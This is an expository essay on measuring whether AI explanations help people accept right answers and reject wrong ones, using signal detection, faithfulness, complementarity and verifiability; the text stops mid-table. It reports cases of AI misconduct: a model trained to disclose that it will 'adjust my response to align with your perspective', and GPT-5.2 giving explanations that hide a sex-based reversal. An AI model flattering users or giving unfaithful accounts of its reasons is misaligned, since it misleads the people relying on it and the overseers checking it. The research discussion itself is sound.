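# Judging AI explanations by whether they help people tell right answers from wrong

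## The judging task and how to score it

Many AI systems explain their answers. A program that screens photographs of skin lesions may shade the patch that most influenced its diagnosis, and a chatbot that solves a physics problem usually writes out the steps. The hope is that these explanations will help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers have tested this in many experiments, mostly on lay people recruited online, but the conclusions depend a good deal on how the results are scored. An explanation can make people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, and this looks like an improvement on several popular measures.

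### The task

In these experiments, a judge sees a question and an AI's answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. The experimenters already know whether it is correct. The judge is normally a person, though a second AI model can stand in for one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) traces the term "judge" to older research on how people take advice from one another, in which a judge hears from an advisor and decides what to do with the advice. Some judges also see an explanation, while others see only the question and answer, which is called the answer-only condition. The difference between the two groups shows what the explanation contributed.

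The explanations themselves come in several kinds:

- Highlighted features: marks on the words of a review, or the regions of an image, that weighed most in the system's output.
- Similar examples: earlier cases that resemble the one in hand, shown with their correct labels.
- Post-hoc explanations: text that a model writes after its answer, to justify it.
- Reasoning traces: text that a model generates before its answer, which the judge may see in full or only in summary.

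Highlights and examples mostly accompany classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed set (genuine or fake, benign or malignant). Some experiments, such as the one in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), show highlights and examples together. Explanations from language models are usually post-hoc text or traces. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that the trace shown to a judge need not be a true log of the model's computation. It can still sway the judge.

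Many experiments add a step in which the judge answers the question alone before seeing the AI's answer, and may then revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It lets experimenters separate people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. But it can also change what the rates mean. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count only the cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI, so their rates aren't comparable with rates computed over every answer. The design also assumes the judge can answer alone, which is reasonable for sorting hotel reviews but much less so for checking a long proof.

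A yes-or-no judgment is a simplification. Ibrahim and colleagues object that a language model's answer can be partly right, that people may accept only some of it, and that a long conversation has no single moment when someone accepts an answer. Questions about one's career or marriage may have no answer key. The scoring that follows suits questions where someone can eventually establish whether the answer was right.

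### Four outcomes and two rates

Every verdict falls into one of four boxes.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer is correct | Hit | Miss (underreliance) |
| AI's answer is wrong | False alarm (overreliance) | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of correct AI answers that the judge accepts. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong AI answers that the judge accepts. Because the judge either accepts or rejects each answer, these two rates capture everything in the table except how many of the AI's answers were correct.

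Overreliance is accepting or following an AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it is a behaviour rather than an attitude, so a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has overrelied, whatever they think of the tool. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. But Raees and Papangelis observe that a person who always follows a highly accurate system will perform well while merely complying with it. They favour a stricter definition, which requires the person to be able to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference.

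### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

Psychologists met the same problem long ago when they studied people listening for faint tones, and they solved it with signal detection theory. Suppose the judge finds each AI answer convincing to some degree. Correct answers are more convincing on average, but answers vary, and some wrong ones are very convincing. The judge accepts every answer that is convincing enough to pass some threshold. H and F then depend both on how far apart right and wrong answers seem to this judge and on where the judge sets the threshold.

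To pull them apart one needs a function, z, that turns a share into a position on a bell curve. Take the share, find the point on the curve with that much of the area to its left, and read off how many standard deviations the point lies from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 per cent lies to the left of a point one standard deviation up, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are

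d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

If impressions of wrong answers average 0 and impressions of correct answers average d′, each with a bell-shaped spread of one standard deviation, and the judge's bar for accepting is k, then z(F) is −k and z(H) is d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels k and leaves d′, the distance between the two averages. Averaging z(H) and z(F) and flipping the sign gives c = k − d′/2, which is how far the bar is above the midpoint between the two averages. So d′ measures discrimination, how well the judge separates correct from wrong answers, and it is 0 for a judge who cannot separate them at all. The criterion c measures acceptance bias, the judge's general readiness to accept, and negative values mean a lean toward accepting.

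Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example in which d′ is 2 and the bar is half a standard deviation below the halfway point, so the judge says yes to 93 per cent of the signals and 31 per cent of the rest. They also recall the discovery in 1949 that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Colleagues found this disturbing and mysterious until it turned out that some radiologists were setting a lower bar than others.

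The formulas assume that the two spreads are bell-shaped and equally wide. If they are not, d′ will change when the bar moves, even though the judge's discrimination has stayed the same. Checking these assumptions takes more than a single pair of rates. It requires confidence ratings, which let the analyst plot H against F at several bars. In small experiments, a judge may also accept every wrong answer, which makes F equal to 1 and z(F) infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the count of hits and to the count of false alarms, and 1 to each total, before computing the rates.

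### Papers that count the other way

Papers use "hit rate" in opposite senses. Berger and colleagues count a hit when a person follows correct advice. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as detecting errors. Chen and colleagues do the same in their experiments with AI models as judges, counting a hit when the judge rejects a wrong answer and a false alarm when it rejects a correct one.

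If a study treats the wrong answer as the signal, its hit rate is 1 − F and its false-alarm rate is 1 − H, where H and F are the rates with the correct answer as the signal. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), d′ is the same under both conventions, but c changes sign. For example, when the judges in Chen and colleagues' study saw no trace, they had a hit rate of 0.99, a false-alarm rate of 0.39 and a c of −0.94. With the correct answer as the signal, H is 0.61, F is 0.01 and c is +0.94, which means the judges were suspicious and accepted almost no wrong answers.

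If a study defines the signal differently, its results may be impossible to convert. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked people whether a set of words contained a certain theme, and counted a hit whenever someone spotted a theme that was there. A hit could mean agreeing with the AI or overruling it, and we can't tell which from the hit and false-alarm rates alone. Even when studies define the signal the same way, the sign of c can differ, because some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science article on signal detection theory, negative values mean a lean toward yes in the text but a lean toward no in the tables.

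### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One judge sees only the answers, and a second, otherwise identical judge also sees explanations.

| | Answer only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 17 |
| Hit rate H | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.50 | 0.85 |
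| Answers accepted in all | 70 | 93 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 79 |
| d′ | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| c | −0.34 | −1.34 |

Correct verdicts rise from 70 in the first column (60 good answers accepted plus 10 bad ones rejected) to 79 in the second (76 plus 3). Accepted errors also rise, from 10 to 17. The judge's threshold for accepting an answer has dropped by one standard deviation, but the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

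Suppose the answer-only judge had lowered the bar until they accepted 76 of the correct answers. With a d′ of 0.67, they would also have accepted about 17 of the wrong ones. Encouraging the judge to be more lenient would therefore have achieved as much as the explanations did.

The data give no sign that the explanations helped this judge tell right answers from wrong, but they don't show that the explanations hurt, either. The drop in d′ is less than one tenth, and with only 20 wrong answers, chance could easily shift d′ by several tenths. A lower bar for accepting answers isn't always bad. The judge accepted 16 more correct answers and 7 more wrong ones, which is a net gain if accepting a wrong answer does about as much harm as rejecting a correct one. It becomes a net loss if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm, as it may well in medicine or security.

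### Why accuracy, agreement and trust miss it

The most common score is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, and 16 of them reported it. In the example, accuracy rises with explanations because the judges say yes more often and the AI is usually right. Changing only the mix of questions, so that half of the AI's answers are wrong, reverses this result. The two judges keep the same H and F, but accuracy now falls from 62.5 per cent without explanations to 55 per cent with them.

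Accuracy can also differ between people who are equally good at telling two kinds of item apart. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two people in a memory test who have the same d′ of 2 but score 84 and 74 per cent, because the lower scorer says yes too readily. Subtracting F from H doesn't fix this. In the invented example, that difference falls from 25 points to 10, which looks like serious harm, but nearly all of the fall comes from a lower threshold for saying yes.

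Agreement is the share of AI answers that the judge accepts. In the example it rises from 70 per cent to 93 per cent, and it would rise just as much if all 23 extra acceptances were errors. A related score, the switch fraction, is the share of cases in which people change their first answer after seeing the AI's. It also doesn't measure whether the change was for the better.

Reported trust measures even less directly whether people can tell right answers from wrong. It comes from questionnaires, and people may follow a system they distrust because they are short of time. When trust does correlate with behaviour, it tends to correlate with acceptance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI also agreed with it more often (correlation 0.425). A judge who has just gone from 70 acceptances to 93 would quite likely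 report more trust, and the questionnaire would not show the 7 extra errors.

A score labelled "appropriate reliance" can be misleading if it combines correct acceptances and correct rejections. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised such a score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in its two comparisons, but found no evidence that people had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

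### Judging work one could not have done

All of this would matter less if judges could always solve the problem themselves, because they could then compare answers and ignore the explanation. But people increasingly judge work that they could not have produced, and then the explanation may be most of the evidence they have. The gap between human and AI accuracy can be wide even on everyday tasks. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51 per cent accuracy, barely better than chance, while the AI advising them was right 87 per cent of the time.

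Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to catch as AI systems improve, because the outputs grow more convincing. Improvement also makes accuracy a worse test of the judge. With an AI that is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who signs everything unread will score 99 per cent and catch no errors. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who design tests of how well people work with AI, use the term "AI floor" in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) for the success rate of a candidate who just hands in the AI's own output. For the 100 invented questions the equivalent is 80, one more than the judge got right with explanations. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts human oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

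## Two other standards: faithfulness to the model and better joint decisions

Helping a judge tell right answers from wrong is only one purpose an explanation might serve. Many researchers want an explanation above all to be faithful, meaning it describes what actually led the model to its answer. Others care more about the decision that follows, and want the person and the AI to decide better together than either would alone. Both groups have good reasons, and each would sometimes prefer an explanation that doesn't help the judge spot errors.

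### Why the real reasons matter

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. An explanation can have either quality without the other. A model may accurately describe how it reached a wrong answer, or give a convincing account that has little to do with what drove its answer.

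Someone who has to accept or reject a single answer may not care how the model reached it, but an auditor has to consider every answer the system will give next year. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Neither answer is plainly wrong, so a judge has no error to catch. But anyone looking for hidden bias would want to know about this reversal, and the model's explanation obscured it.

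Developers who debug a model have a similar need, because a model that reaches right answers for a bad reason will give wrong ones when that reason stops working. For example, a model that agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses will look accurate as long as its users know their subject.

People affected by a decision often want to know what would have changed it. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinic that uses a simple score to decide which patients with chest pain need a cardiologist the same day. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, raised troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) adds 1, and being over 65 adds half a point. A clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1, and the threshold is 2. A nurse whose patient has 1.5 points can see that a raised troponin result would bring the total to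 2.5. The clinic then brings in a chatbot, and when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it replies that it depends on the overall picture.

### Testing an explanation by prediction

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare an explanation with, so researchers test something that ought to follow from faithfulness. Someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting what the model will do on other inputs. This property is called simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first tests with people that isolated what the explanation itself contributed. Their counterfactual test went as follows:

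1. The participant sees an input, its correct label and the model's prediction.
2. The participant sees an altered version of the input and predicts the model's output for it.
3. After a full round of these, the participant repeats the same items, this time with an explanation of each original prediction.
4. The rise in accuracy from the first round to the second is the explanation's contribution.

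In one item, the model had classed the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as favourable. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed a few other words. LIME, an explanation method that estimates how much each word counted towards a prediction, gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment". The altered review still contained both words, which correctly suggested that the prediction would stay the same. Five of six responses were correct after people saw an explanation from LIME or one other method, compared with three of six before seeing one.

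The researchers also guarded against shortcuts. Half the alterations left the model's prediction unchanged, and they balanced the model's right and wrong predictions so that participants couldn't succeed by giving the true label. In a second version, the forward test, participants studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and made their predictions again.

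Hase and Bansal found modest effects when they tested five explanation methods on film reviews and census records, with 32 students who had some training in computing or statistics. LIME raised accuracy by about 11 points on the census records. A method that showed the most similar known example raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. The other 18 comparisons in the two main analyses showed no clear effect, and chance alone would produce about one clear effect in 20 comparisons. Participants' ratings of how well an explanation showed the model's reasons didn't indicate whether they would then predict the model's behaviour correctly.

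### How language models do on the test

Mayne and colleagues ran a counterfactual test on 18 recent language models, with other AI models in place of the human participants. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas among other things. In the medical and business datasets the two cases differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age. Five predictor models saw the first case and the answer that the tested model gave, and predicted its answer to the second case, once without its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

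score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, they have gained 10 of the 30 points available, so the score is 33 per cent. All 18 models scored above zero, from 11 to 37 per cent. An older study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Scores still varied widely by dataset, averaging 6 per cent on moral dilemmas and 43 per cent on diabetes.

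A positive score doesn't prove that an explanation describes the model's own reasons, since any sensible account of the case might help a predictor. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about itself that other models lack. But the replacements still scored between 28 and 33 per cent, roughly nine tenths of what the original explanations scored. The models may reason alike, so that an account of one is nearly true of another. Or the test may mostly reward a clear statement of which factors support which answer, whichever model writes it.

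These scores are averages, and they include some bad failures. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. The tested models had no obvious incentive to hide anything, and a model with such an incentive might score quite differently.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests of this kind suit language models at all, because a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, or to two questions that differ only by a comma. Mayne and colleagues calculated that randomness in the answers of one model, Qwen3-32B, would limit even a perfect predictor to 78 per cent. The model's actual score was 36 per cent, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

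### Training for faithful reasoning traces

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) turn the prediction test into a training method. They add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and run the model with and without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning trace from the run with the cue and predicts the answer from the run without it. If the prediction is correct, the trace counts as faithful. If not, the original model rewrites its trace until the simulator predicts the answer correctly, with a limit of ten rewrites. Training then makes faithful traces more likely and unfaithful traces less likely. The cycle repeats for up to six rounds.

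In one example, a woman who has eaten her husband's last doughnut asks whether it was really that big a deal and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and gave as its reason that the offence was minor. After training, it still agreed, but in its trace it first wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that the answer would be yes, then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

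Hase and Potts's score combined how often the simulator spotted that a cue had changed the answer with how often it correctly found that a cue had not changed it. The score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On one of them, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 12 per cent of the cases in which the cue mattered before training and 87 per cent after, with false alarms below 3 per cent after training.

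The gains were much smaller without planted cues. When the second question was only related to the first (for example, asking for the least of something instead of the most), the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from more consistent answers rather than better traces. Training also did little for cues against an answer, where the score rose from 53 to 57. The method therefore works well on the kind of influence it targets, but there is little evidence yet that it makes reporting more accurate in general.

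This training does not discourage deference. A model can get full marks by following the professor every time, as long as it discloses this in its trace.

### Can a faithful account still mislead?

One objection to judging explanations by faithfulness is that a faithful explanation of a wrong answer may persuade people just as well as an unfaithful one. If a model applies a sound method to a false fact, a faithful explanation will include both, and a judge who doesn't know the fact is false will probably find it convincing. Herrewijnen and colleagues think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they agree that faithfulness is not enough. A faithful explanation may also be too technical for the person who has to use it.

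Defenders can reply that a faithful explanation at least makes it possible for someone to find the flaw. Once the explanation shows that "funny" and "moment" outweighed "sucks", any reader can see that the model misjudged the film review. The woman with the doughnut can see that the answer repeats her own opinion. An unfaithful explanation would have hidden both flaws behind more respectable reasons.

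I think the reply succeeds when the judge can recognise the flaw on sight, as with flattery or reliance on an irrelevant word.

It is much weaker when the flaw is a wrong fact or a subtle error in a long calculation, because the judge needs knowledge the explanation doesn't supply.

### Deciding better together

Other researchers judge an explanation by whether it leads to better decisions. A dermatologist who understands the software perfectly but still misses a cancer hasn't helped the patient. These researchers aim for complementarity, where the person and the AI together perform better than either does alone. Without complementarity, and if performance were all that mattered, an organisation would do better to leave the decision to whichever of the two is stronger.

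Complementarity is rare. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two average performances in standard deviations, with 0.2 considered small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

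When people alone did better than the AI, people and AI together usually beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. Vaccaro and colleagues guess that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI.

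Explanations made no significant difference. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less effort into explanations, but that goes a little far. The comparison is mostly between different experiments, with different tasks and people, so an effect in some settings could easily disappear in the average. Most of the systems were also classifiers rather than language models.

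The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract data. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, though, experiments with explanations showed a larger improvement over people alone (p = 0.002). The team treats this result as exploratory because they tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and because studies with explanations may differ in other ways. The larger improvement could also come from people accepting more answers from an AI that is usually right.

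### Two ways to fall short

A team's overall performance doesn't show why it fell short. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noticed that the usual diagnosis can contradict itself. If a team does worse than the AI alone, people seem to have relied on the AI too little. But a review of the same team's individual decisions may show that most of the loss came from accepting the AI's errors, which looks like relying on it too much.

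Their solution is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each side is to be right in each case. In an invented example, a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 photographs of skin lesions, each benign or malignant, so exactly one of the two is right each time. The AI is right in 45 of the 50 sharp photographs but only 15 of the 50 blurred ones.

| How the doctor settles the 100 disagreements | Expected correct decisions |
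|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 40 |
| Always takes the AI's answer | 60 |
| Takes the AI's answer for all sharp photographs and no blurred ones | 80 |
| Takes the AI's answer 70 times, in the best possible cases (50 sharp, 20 blurred) | 72 |
| Takes the AI's answer 70 times, as this doctor does (45 sharp, 25 blurred) | 66 |

Good judgement could add at most 20 correct decisions, raising the total from 60 for the better of the two alone to 80 for the ideal. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of those 20. This doctor follows the AI 70 times when 50 would be best. Following it too often loses at least 8 correct decisions (80 − 72), a reliance loss of 0.4. Choosing those 70 cases poorly loses another 6 (72 − 66), a discrimination loss of 0.3. Telling the doctor how accurate the AI is might fix the reliance loss, but reducing the discrimination loss would take better information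 about individual cases, or more incentive to use it.

These two losses resemble the criterion c and d′, but they depend on the doctor's own skill as well as on how the doctor treats the AI's answers. The example also shows a problem with calling every accepted error overreliance. Even the ideal decision-maker accepts 5 wrong answers from the AI, because nothing distinguishes those 5 sharp photographs from the other 45.

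Explanations don't help this ideal decision-maker. Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation only reworks the case and the AI's answer, and the ideal decision-maker has already made full use of both. Explanations can therefore help real people only because they fall short of the ideal. The assumption that an explanation adds no new information fits highlighted features well enough, but it fits a language model's text less well, since the text may contain a relevant fact that isn't in the case file.

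Related work tries to measure what is left for an explanation to add:

- *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the value of an AI's answer on its own from its value together with what the person knows. A more accurate AI can be a less useful partner if it mostly repeats what the person could already see.
- *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes aiming explanations at information that the AI's predictions already reflect and people's decisions don't.
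- *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures what an explanation adds to the information already present in people's decisions. In one problem it analysed, the features of the case had plenty to add and the explanations on their own had very little.

This approach has some experimental support. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), online participants saw either no explanation, a standard explanation that divides credit for the AI's prediction among the features (SHAP), or SHAP plus a version built around information that complements people's own. The group that saw both explanations improved most over people working alone.

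### Combining judgements without advice

Explanations may not be the best way to improve decisions. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which people don't see the AI's answer at all. A person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands; if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

They simulated the procedure with more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, some of which used data that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. Two comparisons were roughly ties. It lost the other three, which all involved the fake hotel reviews that people could barely tell from real ones, where the tiebreaker's accuracy was close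 to chance. The procedure requires a second opinion in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

The gain comes from giving more weight to the AI's answer, which was right 77 per cent of the time, rather than from better discrimination. When people disagreed with advice they had seen, they switched to the AI's answer in 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and 20 per cent of those where it was wrong. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the cases where it was right and 53 per cent of those where it was wrong. Calculated from these averages, d′ hardly differs, at 0.43 for people with advice and 0.48 for tiebreakers, while c falls from +0.63 to −0.31.

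On the same rounded averages, always siding with the AI would settle about as many disagreements correctly as the tree does. Berger and colleagues also prefer the tree because a person approves every final decision and people keep practising their own judgement. But the tree requires people who can answer the question unaided, so it is little help with work they could not have done themselves.

### Where the rankings differ

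A faithful explanation does little to help a judge tell whether an answer is right if it contains nothing the judge can check. Suppose a model says that 3 solves an equation. The explanation "Put 3 into both sides and you get 12 each time" lets anyone confirm the answer, even if the model never made that check. "This looks like earlier problems whose answer was 3" might be faithful, but the judge would learn almost nothing from it about whether the answer is right.

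A faithful explanation can also fail to help a judge when the model has bad reasons for right answers. Suppose a model copied ten answers from a professor who was right about eight of them. If the traces show the copying, a judge who disapproves may reject all ten, losing eight correct answers to avoid two errors. An auditor would still want to know about the copying, but knowing about it doesn't help the judge tell which of the ten answers are right.

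An explanation that changes only how readily the judge accepts answers can improve joint decisions without improving discrimination. In the earlier invented example of 100 questions, the explanations did better on joint decisions only because the AI was usually right. A ranking by joint decisions can therefore change with the mix of questions, while d′ stays the same as long as the judge's hit and false-alarm rates do.

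People can also spot an error without being able to fix it. Suppose an AI gets 20 open-ended questions wrong, and judges accept the same number of its correct answers with either of two kinds of explanation. With the first kind, they reject 16 of the wrong answers but correct only 2 of them. With the second, they reject 12 and correct 8. The first kind is better at helping judges tell right answers from wrong, but the second leads to six more correct final answers.

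Finally, some errors do more harm than others. An explanation that helps people catch nine spelling mistakes in a prescription system's output, but not the one fatal dose, will have a higher d′ than an explanation that helps them catch only the dose. Any sensible score for the joint decision would rank the second explanation higher.

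## The case for measuring how well explanations expose errors

A radiologist who reviews an AI's reports on brain scans must decide whether to sign each one. An explanation that only makes the radiologist more willing to sign adds little, because the hospital could get the same effect by asking the radiologist to be more lenient. So if an explanation is meant to help someone decide whether to accept an answer, its value lies mostly in helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

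Peh and colleagues give a formula for where a checker should set the bar. The checker should reject an answer when their impression of it is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one, where

β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(V_accept + C_reject) / (V_catch + C_miss)]

P(right) and P(wrong) are the shares of the AI's answers that are right and wrong. V_accept is the value of accepting a right answer, and C_reject is the cost of rejecting one. V_catch is the value of catching an error, and C_miss is the cost of missing one. Suppose the AI is right nine times in ten and only the costs matter. If the two costs are equal, β* is 9, and the checker should reject an answer only on strong evidence that it is wrong. If the cost of missing an error is nine times the cost of rejecting a right answer, β* is 1.

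The formula doesn't depend on the particular answer, so an organisation can calculate β* in advance and put it in the instructions. An explanation can provide evidence about the next answer, which the organisation can't supply beforehand.

The argument covers people who judge individual outputs, but not developers and compliance officers, whom *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also counts as overseers. Like auditors, these two groups may need faithful explanations more than checkable ones.

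### Explanations that let people check

Fok and Weld (2023) go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose the question is whether a maze has a way through, and the AI answers yes. Without an explanation, a person must solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the AI also draws its path, they can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick.

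The check can confirm that a maze has a way out but can't rule one out, because another path may work even if the AI's path crosses a wall. A small change to the question can also remove most of the benefit. If the AI has to name the nearest of three exits, a line to its chosen exit helps very little, since either of the others might be nearer. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help.

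Fok and Weld also show that the same kind of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm is enough to verify the answer. Highlights are much less useful for checking whether a film review is positive. In their example, the AI wrongly calls a review positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, which makes the answer seem credible even though the review ends by calling the film terrible.

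Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations didn't let people verify the AI's answer, and people and AI together did no better than the stronger of the two alone. In five, the explanations did allow verification, and the team did better than either alone. In the other three, the team also did better than either alone, but its advantage was just as clear when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

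The theory fits the results perfectly, but this calls for some caution because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. Some of those decisions could have gone either way. For example, questions about long texts appear on both sides of the table. The theory would be more convincing if someone had labelled the explanations before running the experiments.

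Research on human groups offers independent support. Psychologists found that a group usually adopts a correct answer if one member can demonstrate it, as with a mathematical puzzle. Demonstration requires a shared system of rules, enough information, and a member with the ability, motivation and time to show the solution. The others must also know enough to recognise a correct solution, and an explanation may not supply that knowledge.

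### Oversight as error detection

Langer and colleagues similarly argue, from the theory of oversight, that human oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors. They also argue that features of the task, the system and the person can each affect both discrimination and acceptance bias.

Their account covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness. If a hiring system shortlists men and women at different rates, an overseer's objection to the shortlist could be a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another.

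Gaube and colleagues extend the account with three conditions for successful monitoring. Overseers must have access to evidence of a problem, notice it, and interpret it correctly. A drawn path through a maze meets all three conditions. The highlighted film review fails the first, because the highlights leave out the sentence that shows the error. An explanation that mentions a fatal dose on page nine might fail the second.

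Benk and Miller divided the 290 people in their word-theme experiment into five groups, four of which had some form of AI help. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But c was 0.19 lower among people who saw the AI's recommendation than among those with no AI, and 0.34 lower among those who also saw an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same c as those with no AI. Knowledge of the task predicted a person's d′ but not their c. These scores are for spotting themes, so they are only indirect evidence about how people catch an AI's errors.

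### The objection to grading by outcome

Fok and Weld themselves object to grading people by whether the AI's answer turned out to be right. They imagine two identical loan applications. The AI predicts neither borrower will default, and then one does. A loan officer who accepted both predictions would be graded right once and wrong once, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether people rely on whichever is more likely to be right, themselves or the AI.

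The objection that borrowers are unpredictable is a good defense of the loan officer, but it has less force against comparing explanations, because judges with and without explanations face the same borrowers. Chance limits d′ in both groups, and the difference between them still measures what the explanations contributed. Because of this limit, a low d′ on loan decisions doesn't prove that an explanation is bad, and d′ on loans isn't comparable with d′ on mazes.

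Fok and Weld also prefer to measure how well the person and the AI perform together. But one of their own examples shows that this score can differ between two people even when the explanations work equally well for both. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories, and alone they are right 80 and 50 per cent of the time. The AI is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let both of them always tell when it is right. They accept its correct answers and otherwise do the work themselves, so Avery scores 82 per cent and Blake 55. The gap comes entirely from how accurate each is alone.

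### A score made of four cells

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, built a score for language models on this idea. They call the property error verifiability, meaning how far a justification lets a judge assess correctly whether the answer is right. A justification is whatever reasoning or explanation the user sees. The score, v_bal, works as follows:

1. A judge sees the question and the AI's answer, and accepts or rejects the answer.
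2. A judge sees the same question and answer with the justification, and again accepts or rejects.
3. The researchers sort the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is correct and whether the answer-only verdict was right.
4. In each cell, they compute the share of verdicts with the justification that are right.
5. v_bal is the plain average of the four shares.

The four cells are missed errors (wrong answers that the answer-only judge accepted), caught errors (wrong answers it rejected), doubted answers (correct answers it rejected), and trusted answers (correct answers it accepted).

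Equal weights stop a judge from scoring well just by agreeing with an accurate model. Someone who accepts everything gets only 0.5, however accurate the AI is. Two very different judges get the same score:

| Cell | Accepts everything | Guesses | Never changes the answer-only verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
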